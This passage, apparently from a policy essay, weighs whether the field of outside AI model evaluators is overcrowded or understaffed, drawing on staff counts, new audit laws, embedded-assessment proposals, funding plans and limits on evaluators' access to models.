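McAleese lists FAR.AI and Apart as founded in 2022 and classifies both as miscellaneous research, with 45 FTEs between them. If all 45 were counted as evaluators, evaluations would account for 12% of staff at the older organizations instead of none. That is still far below the 41% at organizations founded since 2023, but evaluation would no longer appear limited to those newer organizations.

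People who build tests but never see an unreleased model are even harder to find. Open Philanthropy notes that governments have used LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to test models before release. Outside researchers built both. If a developer runs such a benchmark itself, a count based on who performed each evaluation will include the developer but may omit the people who wrote the questions.

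Outside researchers also test models after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' reports with outside studies of bias, privacy, environmental impact and other social effects. It found developers' reporting sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously. Many of these outsiders would not call themselves AI safety researchers, but their work shows that there is more outside evaluation than system cards suggest, at least for harms that anyone can study in a public product.

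### Too many evaluators or too few

Critics who think the field has put too much into evaluations can point to the newcomers' staff, and some also doubt the value of the work. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluations as the AI safety community's go-to project and argues that they reverse the burden of proof, letting a company carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous instead of requiring the company to justify continuing. The essay also cites the AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. If this argument is right, another evaluator would add little even if every company wanted to hire one.

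Others see a shortage because they compare the number of evaluators with the demand for testing. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum called the supply of outside assessors "relatively nascent" and wrote that few organizations could do rigorous and secure assessments suited to the purpose. Its member companies might use a shortage to justify doing most of the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for evaluators or would-be auditors, would get more work if outside testing expanded. They too concluded that existing organizations could not immediately audit every leading developer to the highest standard, though they thought broad coverage at lower standards was probably achievable. Because the two groups have opposing interests, their agreement is better evidence than either report alone.

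Demand for outside evaluators has grown since then. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that, according to MINT Research, requires yearly outside audits from 2028 for developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. In a White House accord, companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes industry and policymakers looking for evaluators that people will trust. Some existing evaluators have come under attack for their ties to effective altruism.

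Companies and evaluators are also moving towards a more labour-intensive kind of testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes giving outsiders access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to what employees doing similar work have. Most earlier outside evaluations had not included access to a developer's live internal systems. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked every leading developer to embed several evaluation organizations with different expertise.

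If seven developers each took in three evaluation organizations, for example, and each organization sent five people to each developer, the work would require 105 full-time evaluators. METR and Apollo have 50 staff combined on McAleese's list, and some of them do research or administration.

In this example, the niche is both large and short of staff. METR and Apollo account for 26% of the staff at newcomer organizations, excluding the government institute, but they could fill fewer than half of the 105 places. Both can be true because the 26% is relative to staff in other niches, while the shortfall is relative to the work that others want done. Doubling the staff of both organizations would nearly close the gap, but it would also raise the share in evaluations to 41% and make the field look more concentrated.

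Legal requirements don't necessarily create jobs at AI safety organizations. The Illinois audits check whether a company complies with the law, which may suit an ordinary audit firm better than a group that designs tests for scheming. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluation only when companies can find qualified evaluators, so a shortage of evaluators could mean fewer evaluations without any company breaking the rules.

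New capacity could also come from organizations that a list of AI safety groups would leave out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Large firms such as Accenture can move existing staff into evaluation, which could ease the shortage without any new founders. But they may have trouble meeting the Forum's conditions, because the open letter would exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess.

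Funding also constrains outside evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support is too unpredictable and small for the growing demand, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This might let evaluators hire without depending on a single client, though developers would still supply the money. More staff alone would not fix tests that measure the wrong thing, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their outside testing.

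Limited access to models may constrain evaluators more than a shortage of staff. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed these problems on the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators need to stay on good terms with them.

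If several evaluators share one connection, a new organization mostly takes testing time from the others. The niche would then be crowded from a founder's point of view, even though much more testing was needed. A new benchmark builder, or an evaluator that works for a regulator on released models, would not face this limit. Evaluators could help founders judge which constraint matters more by publishing how many requests they decline for lack of staff and how many tests they abandon for lack of time or access.
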